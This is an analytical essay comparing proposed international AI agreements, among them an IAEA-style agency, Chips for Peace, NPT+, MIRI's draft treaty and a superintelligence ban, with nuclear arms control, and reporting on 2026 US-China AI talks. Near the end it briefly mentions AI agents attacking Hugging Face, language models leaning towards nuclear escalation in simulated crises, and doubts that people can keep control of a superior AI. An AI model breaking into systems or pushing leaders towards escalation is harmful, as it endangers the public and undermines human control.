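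**An IAEA for AI** would copy the bargain Eisenhower offered in Atoms for Peace, in which countries accept inspection in return for help with peaceful uses. Supporters want the agency to set standards, do technical research and promote cooperation as well as inspect. Countries without frontier developers would get expertise and perhaps access to models. The strongest objection is that the IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to have the bomb, while an AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China. Hatz finds that many researchers think it would be wrong to copy any single institution and would rather combine functions from several. Even then, an agency can only enforce rules that governments have already accepted, and the hardest question is still what rules they would accept.

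**Chips for Peace**, a framework Cullen O'Keefe published with Lawfare in 2024, also draws on Eisenhower's programme but focuses more on suppliers. Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely, and together withhold essential inputs such as chips from other countries until they join and accept the rules. O'Keefe wrote it for the United States and its allies, but the outsider whose restraint matters most is China. Denying China chips also encourages it to make its own. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), finds that such controls can weaken even when policy does not change, and that they can delay the spread of a technology but may not contain it permanently.

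**NPT+** would let a few countries have advanced AI under agreed norms of use, while the rest went without it and shared the benefits. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) consider this the only multilateral approach with a strong precedent for powerful technologies with military uses. They acknowledge that it may work less well for AI than it has for nuclear weapons. Limits on everyone's development and use of AI would address more risks, but inspectors may never be technically able to verify them. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

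That last point is a serious problem for any cap on AI, and the historical record largely supports it. The 1963 test ban let the superpowers keep testing underground. When they limited missile defences in 1972, they kept their offensive missiles. The naval powers capped battleships in 1922 but could still build submarines and aircraft. Governments might therefore accept a limit on the largest training runs more easily if they could still get most of what they wanted from existing models and specialised systems.

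If neither NPT+ nor limits on everyone would work, Emery-Xu and colleagues turn to an international monopoly, in which a single body would develop the most advanced AI. This revives the idea behind the American plan of 1946. The United States and China would have to give up far more control than the United States and the Soviet Union did under the NPT.

**MIRI's draft agreement** has fifteen articles and would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), Article I follows the first article of the NPT. It would bar members from developing or deploying superintelligence, or letting anyone in their territory work towards it. Members wouldn't have to enforce the ban on countries outside the agreement, but they would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had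 already combined ideas from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention in a draft moratorium.

MIRI's draft is less similar to the NPT than it looks. Article I of the NPT bars countries that have the bomb from passing it on, whereas MIRI's version has no privileged group. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by MIRI's Scher, describes the NPT as a deal that lets the nuclear states keep their weapons, and cites American-Soviet arms control as another precedent. MIRI's draft combines the two, since it limits the leaders and is also meant to stop everyone else.

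*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online as a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets provisional numerical limits. It calls many of them guesses and says a real treaty might leave such details out. The NPT similarly left inspection procedures to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. But the compute limit in an AI treaty would determine which research could continue, so the parties could hardly sign before agreeing on it.

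The strongest objection is that MIRI's draft would require the leading countries to give up the technology they are racing to build because of a danger that experts dispute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains the draft, acknowledges this dispute and says many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. A risk that high would easily justify restraint if everyone took part. But a government that expected its rival to continue would see it differently, because if it stopped alone it would give up the technology and still face much of the risk. The Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained American foreign policy, points out that superpower arms agreements generally had strong verification and a narrow scope, often covering one type of weapon. MIRI's draft is much broader, covering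 much of the AI industry.

**A ban on superintelligence** is the simplest proposal. In the magazine Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that the United States should ban superintelligence at home and then persuade other countries to join. Members would monitor chips and data centres, and use export controls and sanctions against anyone who kept trying to build it. The idea has unusually broad support. Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, both called for a prohibition in 2025.

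Miotti cites nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent, since people also thought it hopeless and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But a ban on superintelligence has to prevent its creation, not only its use, and India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea all built bombs after the NPT opened for signature. The world survived those failures, but by Miotti's own account it might not survive a single superintelligence, so the ban would have to work much better than the NPT has. It also needs a measurable rule, because nobody can say in advance which training run will produce superintelligence. The obvious candidate is a limit on compute, which would make the ban resemble MIRI's draft.

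### Would it divide the world for good?

The NPT's critics have long complained that it divides the world into countries that may have the bomb and countries that may not. Hatz notes that Emery-Xu and colleagues see the same risk in any AI regime run by a club of advanced countries. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that a country's rivals will not think a proposal fair if it locks in that country's lead.

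The charge applies most clearly to NPT+ and Chips for Peace, and it is more serious for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. A country that gave up nuclear weapons could still have a modern economy, but one that gave up advanced AI might fall behind in medicine, industry and science as well as defence. The benefits offered in return would have to be large enough to make up for that.

The benefits offered to states would also have to be reliable. Under the nuclear bargain, a country can buy and own a reactor, although it may still depend on foreign fuel. The safest way to share advanced AI is to keep the weights at home and sell access over the internet, but a supplier can end that access in a day. The American order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed how easily this can happen. A country offered AI on these terms might reasonably prefer a weaker open-weight model that nobody can take back.

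On paper, the proposals to halt superintelligence treat countries more equally than the NPT does, because nobody may build superintelligence. In practice, a freeze would leave the United States and China with the best existing models and most of the chips. They could soften this by giving other countries guaranteed computing time and a say in revising the limits. The agreement would still not be entirely fair, but the NPT was not fair either, and nearly every country joined it.

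### What companies and governments have agreed

No government has proposed any of these designs in negotiations. In September 2026 the pressure for restraint came largely from inside the industry. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised to admit such evaluators to OpenAI, as Amodei had promised for Anthropic, and that Musk endorsed the essay. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned the same month, warning that AI could kill everyone.

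Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, said in a November essay that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly superior AI. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

The Trump administration preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to reports by the Associated Press and Forbes. No court can enforce it, and it does not cover Chinese companies. It could still help with a later treaty if the auditors develop methods that foreign inspectors could also use.

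Talks between the United States and China have moved faster than many people expected, though they started from very little. When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, as China's foreign ministry confirmed (South China Morning Post (2026)). When Xi visited Washington in September, they also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

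The United States and China did not agree on what to call the subject of their dialogue. In the announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote "AI" in both places. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), however, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term.

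Neither government has said what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's test would require a message for many minor break-ins, while the attack on Hugging Face might not have met Chan's. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents so that it could pass the information on.

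On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

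Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. The Chinese account is more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

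Bessent's version is broader than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is also much vaguer. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation. If an officer approves an operation and an AI system then chooses 500 targets, a person has been involved but has not decided on any of the targets. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Seven weeks before the meeting, the Pentagon had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

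It is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting took the place of the formal exchange that the two governments had promised for November.

### Why this is not arms control

Lonergan, writing in War on the Rocks (2026), classes the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. Unlike arms control, the dialogue and the channel set no limits, do not change the balance of AI power, and have no means of verification or enforcement. The Shenzhen understanding is closer to arms control because it concerns how armed forces may act, but it has no text or means of verification, so it is still a statement of intent.

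Such measures address accidents and misunderstandings, which can harm both sides even if neither gives up any advantage. Lonergan worries that an AI system could give a false warning of attack or push leaders towards escalation, and cites research in which some language models leaned towards nuclear options in simulated crises. A quick call could prevent a response to a false alarm, but it would not help much against a government that meant to attack.

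Confidence-building measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Even then, Lonergan sees some value in them, because a country that breaks an established habit gives the others an early warning. She also cautions that negotiating can become an end in itself.

### From the hotline to the treaty

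Some people compare the AI channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Two important treaties followed the hotline, so the comparison makes the AI channel look like a first step toward larger agreements.

| Date | Step | What it restricted | How countries checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1963 | Hotline | Nothing | No check needed |
| August 1963 | Partial test ban | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Their own sensors |
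| July 1968 | NPT | The spread of nuclear weapons | IAEA inspectors |

The order of events is misleading, because both treaties were proposed about five years before the hotline opened. Talks on a test ban began in 1958, and Ireland proposed an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN that same year. The missile crisis gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to want the hotline and to finish a test ban. Public alarm about radioactive fallout also helped the test ban, as did leaving out underground tests, which removed the dispute over inspections. The NPT took five more years, and the obstacle was West Germany's place in NATO, which a hotline could not have resolved.

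American leaders used the hotline as its designers intended during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, to avoid misunderstandings with Moscow. In October 2016 Obama used the system that had grown out of it to warn Putin about interference in the American election, but no agreement on such interference followed.

China and the United States agreed on a hotline between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008, although they have never signed a treaty limiting each other's weapons. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. An AI incident could unfold much faster, so a hotline for such incidents would need technical staff who answer even when relations are bad.

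A communication channel can still help a later treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers under a 1987 agreement, and the centers later carried the routine notices that their missile treaties required. An AI channel could develop the same way if the two governments used it first for accidents and later for notice of very large training runs. But they would have to choose to do that, and both have given reasons for not accepting limits.

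### The reasons against limits

The Trump administration's main reason is that it expects to win. "Whoever wins SI wins", Trump said after returning from Shenzhen. He has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", but also that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations" for safety. His condition was that they not destroy trillions of dollars of value. Bessent's reason is defence against AI-based cyberattacks, which he blames on Chinese models. He argues that the best protection is for American companies to stay at the frontier (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

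This reasoning supports keeping up with China, but it does not rule out a limit on both countries. If American companies need a lead to defend against Chinese models, a cap that stopped both sides' largest training runs could preserve that lead for a while. China would object to the cap because it could preserve the American lead.

Some American critics add that China would cheat. NIPP argues that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. It compares this with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct in arms control, and says China would gain a "net advantage" by slowing others down while speeding up itself. The two legal systems do differ in this way, so a treaty that relies on trust would be a bad idea. But the Soviet record is mixed, and the worst known cheating was on the biological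 weapons treaty, which had no inspectors. The objection is strongest while nobody has good tools for checking what AI chips are doing.

China publicly supports international rules for AI but objects to American control of the technology. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. China would see Chips for Peace as such a group. Asia Times reports that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators told readers that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, and that it would keep tightening its controls. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued its new limits on renting computing power abroad.

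China's further reason is that it wants to lead too. Its latest five-year plan, in which AI is central, calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. A cap agreed now would hold China in second place unless the United States accepted a stricter limit, and no American official has suggested that.

McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the present relationship allows. A scare shared by both governments might make more possible, as the Cuban missile crisis did in 1962. The attack on Hugging Face was less likely to have that effect because the agents came from one American company and attacked another. Lonergan mentions a closer example, a false AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran.
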